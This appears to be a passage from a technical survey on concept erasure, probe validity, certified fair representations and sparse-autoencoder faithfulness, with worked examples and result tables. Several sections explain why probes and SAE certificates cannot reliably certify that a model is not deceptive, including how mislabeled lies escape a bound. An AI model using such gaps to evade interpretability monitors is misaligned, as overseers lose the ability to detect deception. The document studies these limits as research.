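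Some of this is provably unavoidable. If the tube and the diagnosis are statistically associated, the average activations with and without the tube cannot be equal both overall and within each diagnosis unless the activations lose their linear information about the diagnosis.

LEACE also guarantees equal averages only for the data used to fit it. He and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image networks. After erasure, the area under the ROC curve was:

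| Probe | Data | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Faces used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | New faces | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small nonlinear network | New faces | 0.863–0.903 |

The small excess for linear probes on new faces is consistent with errors from estimating averages on a finite sample. The result for nonlinear networks is more serious because it shows that the problem in the a·b case also arises in practice. These activations still contain plenty of information about the erased attributes in a form that linear probes can barely detect.

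### What a later linear classifier can recover

Erasure might still be enough if everything that reads the activations afterwards is linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that this depends on how many classes the later classifier can predict.

Suppose half of the inputs contain the concept and no linear threshold detects it with accuracy above 50% + ε. Then the rate at which any linear yes-or-no classifier outputs "yes" differs by at most 2ε between inputs with and without the concept. With ε = 1%, the difference is at most two percentage points. The bound requires low accuracy, which equal averages don't guarantee. The a·b points don't meet this requirement, since a threshold reaches 75% accuracy on them.

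The protection can fail when a classifier has four possible answers. A classifier can score the four quadrants of the (a, b) plane as a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b, then choose the highest. Each score is linear, but choosing the highest is not, and the chosen quadrant reveals whether a and b have the same sign. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the BERT biographies after an earlier linear method had erased gender. Classifiers with four to eight answers recovered almost all the gender information.

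Those classifiers were trained specifically to leak gender, so the experiment shows that leakage is possible, not that an ordinary profession classifier leaks as much. Still, a language model's last layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the bound for yes-or-no answers doesn't cover it.

### Richer classes of probe

The LEACE theorem extends to nonlinear probes that are linear in a fixed list of features φ(h). No such probe beats a constant guess if and only if the average of φ(h) is the same with and without the concept. For the a·b points, adding the product to the list gives φ(h) = (a, b, ab), whose averages are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so a probe that is linear in these features can detect the hidden concept.

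Kernel methods do this with very long or infinite lists of features. But the protection covers only the chosen list, and Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel don't generalise well to others. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compares several earlier erasers on BERT's activations for three datasets. Even after the best of these erasers was applied, nonlinear probes detected race or gender with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

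Obliviator trains a network to transform the activations while minimising the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. This criterion sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activations and functions of the concept. With suitable kernels, it is zero exactly when the activations and the concept are statistically independent, so a value of zero would establish that the activations carry no information about the concept.

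In practice, Akbari and colleagues estimate the criterion from a sample, and training only pushes it towards zero. After Obliviator, the performance of the nonlinear probes they tried fell close to chance. This is good evidence about those probes, but it doesn't prove independence, and a different probe might do better.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against all nonlinear probes requires either destroying the activations or knowing in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no feasible probe would find it. The next section describes encoders designed from the start to allow a guarantee against every later classifier.

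Independence also has to hold jointly for everything the later layers receive. In the a·b example, neither a nor b alone carries information about the product, but together they determine it. In a transformer, the later layers combine activations from many token positions, so proving independence at one position is not enough.

### A probe that detects something the model ignores

A probe can also mislead by detecting a concept that has no effect on the output. Suppose the activations are again (a, b), the head outputs a, and the concept is b. A linear probe detects the concept perfectly. If a specification requires this probe's score to stay low, the verifier will return counterexamples in which the model behaves no differently from usual.

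Similarly, the layers of BERT where linear probes read parts of speech best differ from those where erasing parts of speech does the most harm. Previous work found that the probes work best in the earlier layers. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer at a time, BERT's predictions suffered most at layer 11 and changed only mildly up to layer 8.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models to avoid mentioning a concept and kept only the responses that didn't mention it. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes still scored the concept higher than in matched prompts where it didn't come up. At the last token, the difference peaked at 0.28 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers.

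An instruction not to discuss a concept can activate a probe for that concept, partly because the instruction names it, although the effect remained when the instruction described the concept without naming it. The responses also stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, so the model may not ignore it entirely. Even so, a specification that required a weapons probe to stay low would reject the harmless instruction "do not discuss weapons".

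### Control tasks

High accuracy may also come from the probe itself. A powerful enough probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the activations contain nothing useful for the task except the identity of each word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, train a probe to predict these labels from the activations, and test it on new sentences with the same word labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If a probe does much better on the real task than on the control task, memorisation is less likely to explain its accuracy.

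Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, use related checks on probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. In one, they train a probe on randomly assigned labels and test it on the true ones. This check is much weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, because no probe can learn the true labels from random ones, however good it is at memorising. Their other check is more informative, because it leaves the probe little room to memorise thousands of examples. They compress the activations before training, and the probes remain accurate with fewer than 80 parameters, compared with 4,096 for a full linear probe on Llama-3-8B.

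Passing a control task supports the claim that the activations encode the concept. It doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, since the probe for b in the example above would also pass.

### Removing the components behind a probe's score

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied use more directly by tracing where a probe's score comes from. They approximate the nonlinear parts of a language model with sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and compute how much each feature contributes to a chosen number. They do this once for the probe's score and once for the score of the next token. They then switch off the features that matter only to the probe, only to the next token, or to both. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

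| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only behind the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only behind the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features that only the toxicity probe relied on cut the probe's score by more than half without changing any predicted tokens. The researchers conclude that a model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output.

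The evidence for a clean separation is weaker than it looks. The features in the second row were chosen partly because they were not among the important contributors to the next token, so removing them was unlikely to change it. The features behind both the probe's score and the next token matter at least as much to the probe, and removing them often changes the token. On Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features behind only the truthfulness probe changed neither the token nor the probe's score, so that case shows no separation.

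The test also covers only the most likely next token, whereas a toxicity signal might affect the wording several sentences later. The experiment does show that a probe's score can change a lot without any immediate change in behaviour. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the output has changed.

### One probe result, four claims

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, argue that people use a probe's accuracy to support four different claims: that the concept can be decoded from the activations, that the activations form a particular shape, such as a helix, that the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one, and that the output depends on it. They tested these claims on addition and multiplication of numbers up to 99 in three language models, because arithmetic lets them name every intermediate quantity.

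When a model computes 23 × 17 = 391, a probe may detect that the answer ends in 1. But 3 × 7 = 21 already determines that digit, so the probe could be detecting the 21 instead. One test for this removes the related quantities from the activations and checks whether the evidence for the shape gets weaker. A second test measures whether the output depends on the shape. It replaces the part of the activations that carries the shape with its average, and counts the output as dependent if the score of the correct answer changes by at least 0.5 more than it does for random directions.

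Each test covers one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the activations. Without any preparation of the activations, the quantity could be decoded in 89% of 1,620 combinations. Of the 1,330 combinations that reached the later tests, the shape belonged to the quantity itself in only 19%, and 46 met all four criteria.

The figure of 46 exaggerates the problem for specifications. A threshold on a probe doesn't require the activations to form a helix, and the last digit of a product could hardly have a shape of its own when another quantity determines it. It is more relevant whether the output depends on the tested directions, and about 42% of the 1,330 combinations passed that test. In the rest, those directions had little effect on the answer. It also matters whether the probe detects the concept itself or something else, because a probe for harmful requests that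 really detects the names of chemicals would be a poor basis for a specification.

### What interventions add

Defenders of probes can reply that these experiments also show how to validate a probe, by changing the activations along its directions and measuring the effect on the output. This tests more than the probe's accuracy can. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that a probe reads with the same part from another problem, the score of the other problem's answer rose. For the main quantities in the calculation, it rose by an average of 1.70 more than with random directions. A correlation between the activations and the concept would not by itself predict this. The earlier BarrierSteer experiment is similar evidence, because BarrierSteer's gradients suppressed harmful responses better than fixed changes did.

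An intervention can still create an effect that never occurs on real inputs. Suppose h = (s, 0), where s is +1 or −1 and represents the concept, and the head outputs the second activation. The head's output is then 0 for both values of s, yet a probe along the direction (1, 1) predicts s perfectly. If we take an input with s = −1 and replace its component along that direction with the component from an input with s = +1, the activations become (0, 1) and the output changes to 1. The edit activates a pathway that is inactive on every real input. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with random directions doesn't rule this out.

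The absence of an effect also doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the concept. If a network stores the concept in two places, removing one copy may change nothing because the later layers can read the other. This could also explain some of the unchanged tokens in the experiments by Palit and colleagues.

A verifier can check all edits of a certain kind instead of testing a few. For a direction v, it can try to prove that the head k gives the same label for h + tv as for h, for every h in a region R and every t up to a limit. If the head is linear, this holds for every t when v is perpendicular to the difference between every two labels' weight vectors. The proof shows that the label doesn't depend on v in R. It shows the same for the concept only if v carries everything the activations contain about the concept, which no proof about the head can establish.

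For some purposes, a linear probe is enough. The guardrail classifiers described earlier end in a single linear score and a yes-or-no decision, so the bound by Ravfogel and colleagues applies to them. If no linear threshold could detect mentions of a minority group with more than 51% accuracy on balanced data, the classifier's flagging rate could differ by at most two percentage points between texts that mention one and texts that don't. A linear probe can also support a claim about how often a concept goes undetected, if someone has measured the probe's miss rate on suitable inputs. A later section derives the resulting probability bound.

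## Fair representations with certificates

Linear erasure gives no protection against a nonlinear classifier trained on the erased activations. This matters when one organisation shares data and others decide how to use it. Suppose an insurer (the data producer) passes patient records to several companies (the data consumers), which will use them for predictions the insurer can't foresee. The insurer can run each record x through an encoder g and release only the vector z = g(x), called a representation. It wants a guarantee that nobody can use these vectors to treat people unfairly based on a protected attribute such as gender. The guarantee has to be a specification over z, because the producer doesn't know which classifier k a consumer will train.

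The form of the proof depends on the definition of fairness. Individual fairness requires similar people to get the same decision, while demographic parity requires different groups to get positive decisions at the same rate.

### Proving that similar people get the same decision

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, start from a written rule that defines which people are similar. One rule treats two people as similar if their records match in every category except race and their numerical entries differ by at most α. Let S(x) be the set of all possible records similar to x. The producer computes

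ε = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖∞ over all x′ in S(x),

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any coordinate. All similar people therefore have representations in a box around z that extends ε in each direction. The consumer receives z and ε, and tries to prove that k gives the same label everywhere in the box. If this succeeds, k(g(x′)) = k(g(x)) for every x′ in S(x). The consumer needs to know neither the original record nor the rule.

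Both proofs use mixed-integer linear programs, as the proof for Audi's steering network did. The producer's program also has a 0-or-1 variable for each value of a category, and exactly one of them must be 1. Solving one such program for each coordinate of z gives ε.

Suppose the representation is a single number, z = 2·income − 0.1·s, where s is 0 for men and 1 for women. The rule counts two people as similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.05, regardless of gender. For a man, similar people have representations between z − 0.2 and z + 0.1, so ε = 0.2. If the consumer approves everyone with z above 1, a man at 1.5 gets a certificate, because every value in the box from 1.3 to 1.7 is approved. A man at 0.85 doesn't get one because his box extends to 1.05, even though everyone similar to him lies between 0.65 and 0.95 and is also rejected.

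To keep ε small, Ruoss and colleagues train the encoder by repeatedly searching for similar people whose representations are far apart and moving those representations closer together. The encoders have at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and 20 outputs, and the consumer uses logistic regression. The table shows results for a rule that ignores the listed attributes and allows each numerical entry to differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The first figure in each pair is for an encoder trained without the fairness goal.

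| Prediction | Ignored attributes | Accuracy | People certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 83.3%, 81.3% | 47.5%, 97.6% |
| Reoffending | Race | 65.6%, 63.7% | 30.9%, 75.6% |
| Violent crime in a community | State | 84.4%, 81.5% | 6.2%, 63.3% |
| Credit risk | Gender | 76.0%, 70.0% | 68.0%, 95.5% |
| Mortality | Gender, age | 80.7%, 80.7% | 24.7%, 97.3% |
| Passing the bar exam | Race, gender | 84.4%, 84.5% | 11.6%, 28.9% |

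Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset. For a network with 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs, the exact solver took 31.9 seconds per person on the income data and certified 92.6% of people. An approximate method took 1.13 seconds per person and certified 91.4%.

The result for credit risk is nearly worthless, because a classifier that gave everyone the same label would be certified for everyone, and this classifier does no better than that. Its balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two labels) is 49.8%. Giving everyone the most common label, which 71% of people in the test data have, would score 50%.

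A rule that counts people as similar only if they differ in a category such as gender, and in no numerical entry, is also easy to satisfy. Deleting the gender column would make ε zero and certify everyone, because similar people would then have identical entries. A classifier could still disadvantage women through entries correlated with gender. If most nurses in the data are women, a classifier that rejects nurses disadvantages women, even though changing only the gender entry never changes its decision.

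Each certificate covers one person and one classifier, and holds regardless of the rest of the population. If a consumer won't attempt the second proof, there is no guarantee.

### A bound for every later classifier

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) bounds the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, for every classifier that anyone could train on the representation. The bound is possible because the encoder is restricted to finitely many outputs. The encoder is a decision tree, and everyone who reaches the same leaf, or cell, gets the same vector. Training favours splits that separate the labels but leave the two groups mixed within each cell. In one tree with six cells, for example, a cell contains everyone over 24 who has at least a bachelor's degree and works in management, business or science.

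A later classifier sees only the cell, so it can only choose which cells get a positive decision. Let p₀(i) and p₁(i) be the shares of the two groups in cell i. The gap is largest when the positive cells are exactly those more common in one group, which gives

gap ≤ ½ Σ |p₀(i) − p₁(i)|.

Suppose there are three cells, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0 and 30%, 30% and 40% in group 1. The bound is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A classifier that accepts only the third cell reaches this bound, because it accepts 20% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. No classifier over these cells can have a larger gap in acceptance rates, whatever its complexity or purpose.

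The true shares are unknown, so FARE estimates them from a sample. It uses an equivalent form of the bound, 2A − 1, where A is the balanced accuracy of the best possible attempt to guess someone's group from the cell. In the example, A is 0.6. FARE computes an upper limit S* for A in three steps, each on a separate part of the data:

- It puts a confidence interval around each group's share of the population.
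- It puts a confidence interval around the mix of groups in each cell and takes the least favourable value.
- It averages these values over the sample and adds a margin for error in the sizes of the cells.

The certificate is T* = 2S* − 1. FARE allows error probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5% in the three steps, so T* is a valid bound with 95% confidence. In the example with three cells, if the groups are equally large and the sample matches the true shares, 1,000 records per step give a T* of about 0.48. With 100,000 records per step, T* falls to about 0.23, close to the true value of 0.2.

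On health insurance data, with people under and over 60 as the groups, a classifier trained on one representation reached 79.3% accuracy. The measured gap between the groups was 26.2 percentage points, and the certified upper bound was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every gap stayed below the bound.

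More cells preserve more information but loosen the bound. In one series of trees, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% and the certificate from 0.138 to 0.303, although the measured gap fell slightly. Representations with tight certificates can retain little information useful for prediction. Jovanović and colleagues also tested the health representations on five tasks not used in training. For three of them, they could obtain a certificate of 0.12, with accuracies of 69.5%, 66.1% and 63.0%. Judging from the label frequencies that Ruoss and colleagues report for the same data, always predicting the more common label would achieve about 67.9%, 65.1% and 61.9%.

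The 95% also applies to only one encoder at a time. If a producer computes certificates for a hundred encoders on the same data and publishes the lowest, the chance that the published certificate is wrong can be well above 5%.

### Why the number of cells matters

An encoder might sort people into a million equally common cells, each containing only men or only women. The cell then determines gender, so the true worst-case gap is 1. An auditor with 1,000 labelled records would have seen at most 0.1% of the cells and could only guess about the rest, so tests would suggest that the representation hides gender well. FARE's bound would correctly be near 1, because its formula uses the worst case for unseen cells.

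*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2021) shows that a finite sample can certify parity if and only if the encoder keeps the chi-squared mutual information between records and representations finite for every distribution of the records. This quantity measures how much a representation reveals about its record. Gitiaux and Rangwala satisfy the condition by adding Gaussian noise to the encoder's output, which makes records harder to tell apart.

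Using finitely many cells also lets FARE avoid a problem with finite lists of fairness tests. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any such list and still fail another test. Linear erasure makes the groups' averages equal, which amounts to passing a finite list with one test per activation. With FARE, one test per cell is enough, because the groups' shares of the cells determine the gap for every possible classifier.

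### Neural encoders and weaker guarantees

Decision trees suit tables of records but not images or text. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, extend the approach to neural encoders and let the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. They train an encoder on most of the data, train an adversary to predict the protected attribute from its output, and measure the adversary's gap on records they set aside. If a confidence bound on that gap exceeds the limit, the method returns no encoder. They don't test another encoder on the same records, because after repeated tries one that exceeds the limit could pass by chance.

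In their experiments, the gap stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended, while FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the limit. But their theorem assumes an optimal adversary, and a trained network only approximates one. If the network fails to learn some pattern, the measured gap is too small. Their result is therefore a careful test against a strong adversary rather than a bound that holds without one, as FARE's does.

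Other recent bounds depend on assumptions about the later classifier or the training process. *FairSplit* (2026) bounds a smoothed version of the parity gap using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, but the proof requires a linear classifier. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) derives bounds for replacement heads under assumptions about the data and the trained network. With more data, its bound on the dependence between representation and attribute approaches the level an ideal encoder would achieve, which may be above zero.

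### When parity holds and decisions are still unfair

Decisions can have a valid certificate of parity and still be ones that many people would consider unfair. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) altered Dutch census data to make the outcome to be predicted much rarer in one group, then removed information about groups from representations of the data. The parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

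Matsui Smola and Smola show that some such cost is unavoidable. Take a yes-or-no decision, and let its signal be the rate of "yes" among people with the outcome minus the rate among people without it. Then

signal × difference in base rates ≤ parity gap + error-rate gap,

where a base rate is the share of a group with the outcome. Suppose the base rates are 60% and 40%, and the decision is "yes" for 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of those without it. The signal is 0.6, so the two gaps must add up to at least 0.12. If both gaps are zero, the signal must be zero too. This doesn't invalidate FARE's bound, but it limits how useful a representation with a very low bound can be when base rates differ.

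Changes in the population threaten the guarantee more directly, because FARE's bound applies only to the population the producer sampled. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates and then made the outcome rarer in one group, changing nothing else. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. According to *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), no encoder designed without access to the later data distribution can guarantee parity.

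### Which conditions fail for deception

A similar certificate for a language model would bound how well anything computed from its activations could distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones. FARE can count men and women in each cell because the data record everyone's gender, but conversation logs don't record which replies are deceptive. Someone has to judge each reply, and the most successful lies are the hardest to label.

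Such errors can invalidate the bound. Suppose 10 of every 100 replies are deceptive and the labellers find 8 of them. Suppose also that the replies labelled deceptive and those labelled honest are distributed identically over the cells, so the bound for the labels is zero. The two missed deceptive replies could still both fall in a cell that contains no honest replies, as long as that cell holds the same share, about 2%, of each labelled group. A classifier that flags every reply in this cell would catch about 22% of all deceptive replies and no honest ones.

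The method of Ruoss and colleagues needs a rule that generates every similar record, so a label is not enough. In a table, the rule can change the gender entry, but no single edit turns a deceptive reply into an honest one that is otherwise the same. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) addresses a similar difficulty with photographs, where no pixel records age or skin colour. It uses a generative model to alter these attributes and certifies that the altered images get the same decision. The certificate therefore still depends on the concept link, here between the generative model's changes and the attributes they are supposed to alter.

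Language models also lack an encoder built for the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the vector at the last token almost surely identifies the whole prompt. Nearly every prompt therefore has its own cell, and FARE's bound would be close to 1. Rounding the activations to a few cells or adding noise would allow a better bound, but the later layers need detailed activations to produce text. A sample of past conversations also would not represent future ones if users were deliberately looking for unusual prompts.

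Even with perfect labels, removing all information about deception from the activations may be the wrong goal. A person's gender is a fact about the input that an encoder can discard, but whether a reply is deceptive depends partly on what the later layers compute from the activations. If the activations determine a recognisably deceptive reply, they contain the information that it is deceptive, and removing that information would require changing the reply.

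The conditions are easier to meet when a language model only supplies the data for a later decision. An employer could run job applications through a model, group the resulting vectors into a few hundred clusters, and give recruiters' software only the cluster numbers. If the employer knows the gender of a large sample of applicants, FARE's procedure would bound the parity gap for any software that receives only those numbers. The bound might be loose, because ordinary clustering ignores fairness. When Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary clustering on income data, the bounds were much worse than those from their trees.

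## Verifying that sparse autoencoder features match the model

A certificate about deception would need labels that conversation logs lack. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to avoid this problem because they learn features without labelled examples. If an SAE listed everything a language model represents, one could pick out the features for lying or harmful requests and prove that they stay at zero. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recall the hope that a complete list of features would let people check that "a model will never lie".

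For a basic SAE, the proof is easy. The box formula for linear scores gives the maximum of e_i·h + c_i, and feature i stays at zero throughout the box exactly when that maximum is at most zero. But this only limits one score over one region, which is the weakest of the five claims about absence. To conclude that the model isn't representing harm, we would also need to know that the SAE reproduces the model's activations, that it contains a feature for harm, and that this feature is active whenever harm is present. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove that the SAE reproduces the activations.

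### SAEs, transcoders and their labels

A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from other tokens, then a small network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. Single neurons in the MLP tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a wider network, in which only a few units are active at a time, to approximate part of the model, and they study that network's features instead.

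An SAE stands in for the residual stream at one layer. It computes

SAE(h) = W·φ(Eh + c) + b ≈ h,

where row i of E is e_i, and φ replaces negative values with zero in the basic design. A variant called TopK keeps only the k largest features. GPT-2's SAE turns 768 activations into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical test sentence at layer 6.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but its output approximates the MLP's output, so TC(h) ≈ MLP(h). *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced transcoders to trace a calculation from feature to feature through the MLP. This is a harder task than an SAE's because a transcoder has to approximate a calculation rather than just reconstruct its input.

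A language model usually writes the labels, which are descriptions of 10 to 20 tokens, and then tests them. In the test described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model uses only the label to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real values.

### The box around a reworded sentence

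Ladner and Althoff want an interpretation to remain valid when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. In principle, the set of inputs should contain every combination of synonyms. To build this set, they take the smallest convex region containing the input vectors of each word's synonyms and combine these regions across the sentence. A verifier would have to propagate the set through all the blocks up to layer k, which usually gives bounds too loose to use, so the experiments take a different set.

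The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and in each one chose a word with many meanings. They reworded the text before that word, ran the rewordings through the model, and found the smallest box containing the activations at the chosen word. In the mildest version, they replaced one word with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary. In the medium version, they replaced every content word before the chosen one, and in the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence.

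Like the safeNLP boxes, this box may leave out untested rewordings and include points that no sentence produces.

### δ-equivalence

An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H if

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

which means that no coordinate of the rebuilt vector is off by more than δ. For a transcoder, the condition is ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. Ladner and Althoff call the stand-in faithful if δ is small enough, but they set no threshold.

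This condition is necessary because stable features alone don't show that the interpretation matches the model. Large constants in c could make the same few harmless features dominate for every input. The interpretation would then stay the same however the input was reworded, regardless of what the model was doing.

The check for δ-equivalence uses a network with two branches that both receive h. One branch is the MLP (or, for an SAE, passes h through unchanged), and the other is the stand-in. The network outputs the difference between the two branches, and the verifier tries to prove that every coordinate of this difference lies between −δ and δ.

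Analyzing the two branches together can give a tighter bound on their difference than bounding each one separately. Suppose h is a single number between 1 and 3 and the stand-in outputs 0.9h. The branches range from 1 to 3 and from 0.9 to 2.7, so separate bounds allow a difference as large as 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. The actual difference is 0.1h, which never exceeds 0.3.

The verifier keeps this connection by replacing each nonlinear unit with a straight line plus an error interval. For example, if a unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, max(0, x) always lies within 0.25 of the line 0.5x + 0.25. With these lines in place, the three steps of the stand-in multiply out to a single matrix. For GPT-2, this matrix has 768 rows and columns, so the verifier doesn't have to handle a set in 24,576 dimensions. But the error intervals add up, and every feature that may be active or inactive in the box contributes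 one. Ladner and Althoff checked the steps they added to the verifier in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

For each sentence and layer, a search looks for the smallest δ that the verifier can prove. It halves δ after each success and doubles it after each failure until it can narrow down the value. A gradient-based attack also searches the box for the largest difference. The true worst case lies between the largest difference the attack finds and the smallest δ the verifier proves.

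### Larger gaps in later layers

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified gap for the SAE was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own activations can differ between rewordings. Both the observed and certified gaps grew in later layers, so a weak verifier can't fully explain the growth. The same trend appeared in SAEs for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. GPT-2's transcoders generally had larger gaps than its SAEs.

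The certified gap also depends heavily on how much the text changes. These are the medians for an SAE with 131,072 features at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B:

| Rewording | Features that may or may not be selected | Observed gap | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Rephrased sentence | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

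This SAE keeps only 32 of its 131,072 features at a time. In the last row, the verifier can rule out almost none of the 131,072 as one of those 32.

Ladner and Althoff suggest that the stand-ins fail to capture the more complex connections made by later layers. Part of the trend may simply come from measuring the gap as an absolute distance. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as each block adds to them, so the same relative error gives a larger δ.

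A different measure gives the opposite trend. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer of Llama-3-8B with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the later layers on the result. On ordinary web text, the loss per token changed by an average of 10.4 bits at layer 4 but only 0.9 bits at layer 30. The most likely next token stayed the same 0.8% of the time at layer 4 and 67% at layer 30. The test may understate how well SAEs work at early layers, because it kept only the largest features even for SAEs trained with another rule. In GPT-2, depth made little difference.

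The two results are compatible because one concerns the worst point in a box and the other the average effect on predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a statistical upper bound on the model's average loss from the SAE version's loss. They count the bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. This is a weak standard for Llama-3-8B, where uniform guessing gives a loss of 17.0 bits and the model's measured loss is 5.3 bits. They explicitly leave open what the features mean.

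### Retraining the SAE on whole boxes

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with 600 of their sentences. The verifier computes a set of differences over each box, and their verification-aware training adds a penalty for the size of that set. Training on individual bad points is weaker, because the SAE can improve at those points and stay poor elsewhere in the box.

Verification-aware training reduced the median certified gap by about 90%. The SAE also became sparser, with active features on the original sentences falling from 74 to 14. But retraining changes what the features respond to, so someone would have to recheck the old labels.

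The certified gap is still large after retraining. In a comparison of training settings, its median was between 48 and 60, and the gap exceeded 800 for a quarter of the sentences. Yet the boxes at this layer typically extend only 0.69 from their centre in their widest coordinate, so a stand-in that always returned the centre of one such box would have a gap of at most 0.69 on that box. The retrained SAE's true gap may be far below the certified one, but the proof doesn't establish that.

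Tests with fixed-size boxes show more clearly what retraining achieves. The table shows the median certified gap at layer 6.

| Distance from centre in every coordinate | Original SAE | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining the SAE improves the bound for all but the smallest boxes. For those, it makes the bound worse, probably because the retrained SAE reconstructs even unaltered activations less accurately.

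### Which features survive rewording

People who audit a model with an SAE look at the SAE's features rather than its reconstruction, so Ladner and Althoff compare the 20 strongest features before and after a change. They use the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

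| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All earlier content words | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
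| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The paper highlights drops of 73% and 95%, which match those for the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, the least stable stand-in in the table. More importantly, they come from an attack that searches the box for the point with the least overlap, so they don't measure the overlap between two actual sentences, which may well be higher.

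The paper's main example has the same limitation. It uses the word "culture" in a request about growing a laboratory sample, with "someone" changed to "somebody" as a typical rewording. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B's SAE had biological labels, and all four were gone at the point the attack found. But the attack changed the activations directly, so the example doesn't show that "somebody" or any other wording would make those features disappear. Even on the original sentence, another of the eight features was labeled "copyright / licensing".

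To get a guarantee, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value of every feature over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest value. Even for the retrained SAEs, this test confirms only 2 or 3 of the original 20 features, so the guaranteed index is only 0.05 to 0.08.

The test is stricter than necessary because two features may rise and fall together. Suppose one feature has the value h + 1 and another the value h, with h between 0 and 5. The first is always larger, but the test can't rule out that the second is larger, because the first can be as low as 1 and the second as high as 5. Bounding the difference between the two features would avoid this. Before φ is applied, that difference is linear in the activations, so the box formula would give its exact range.

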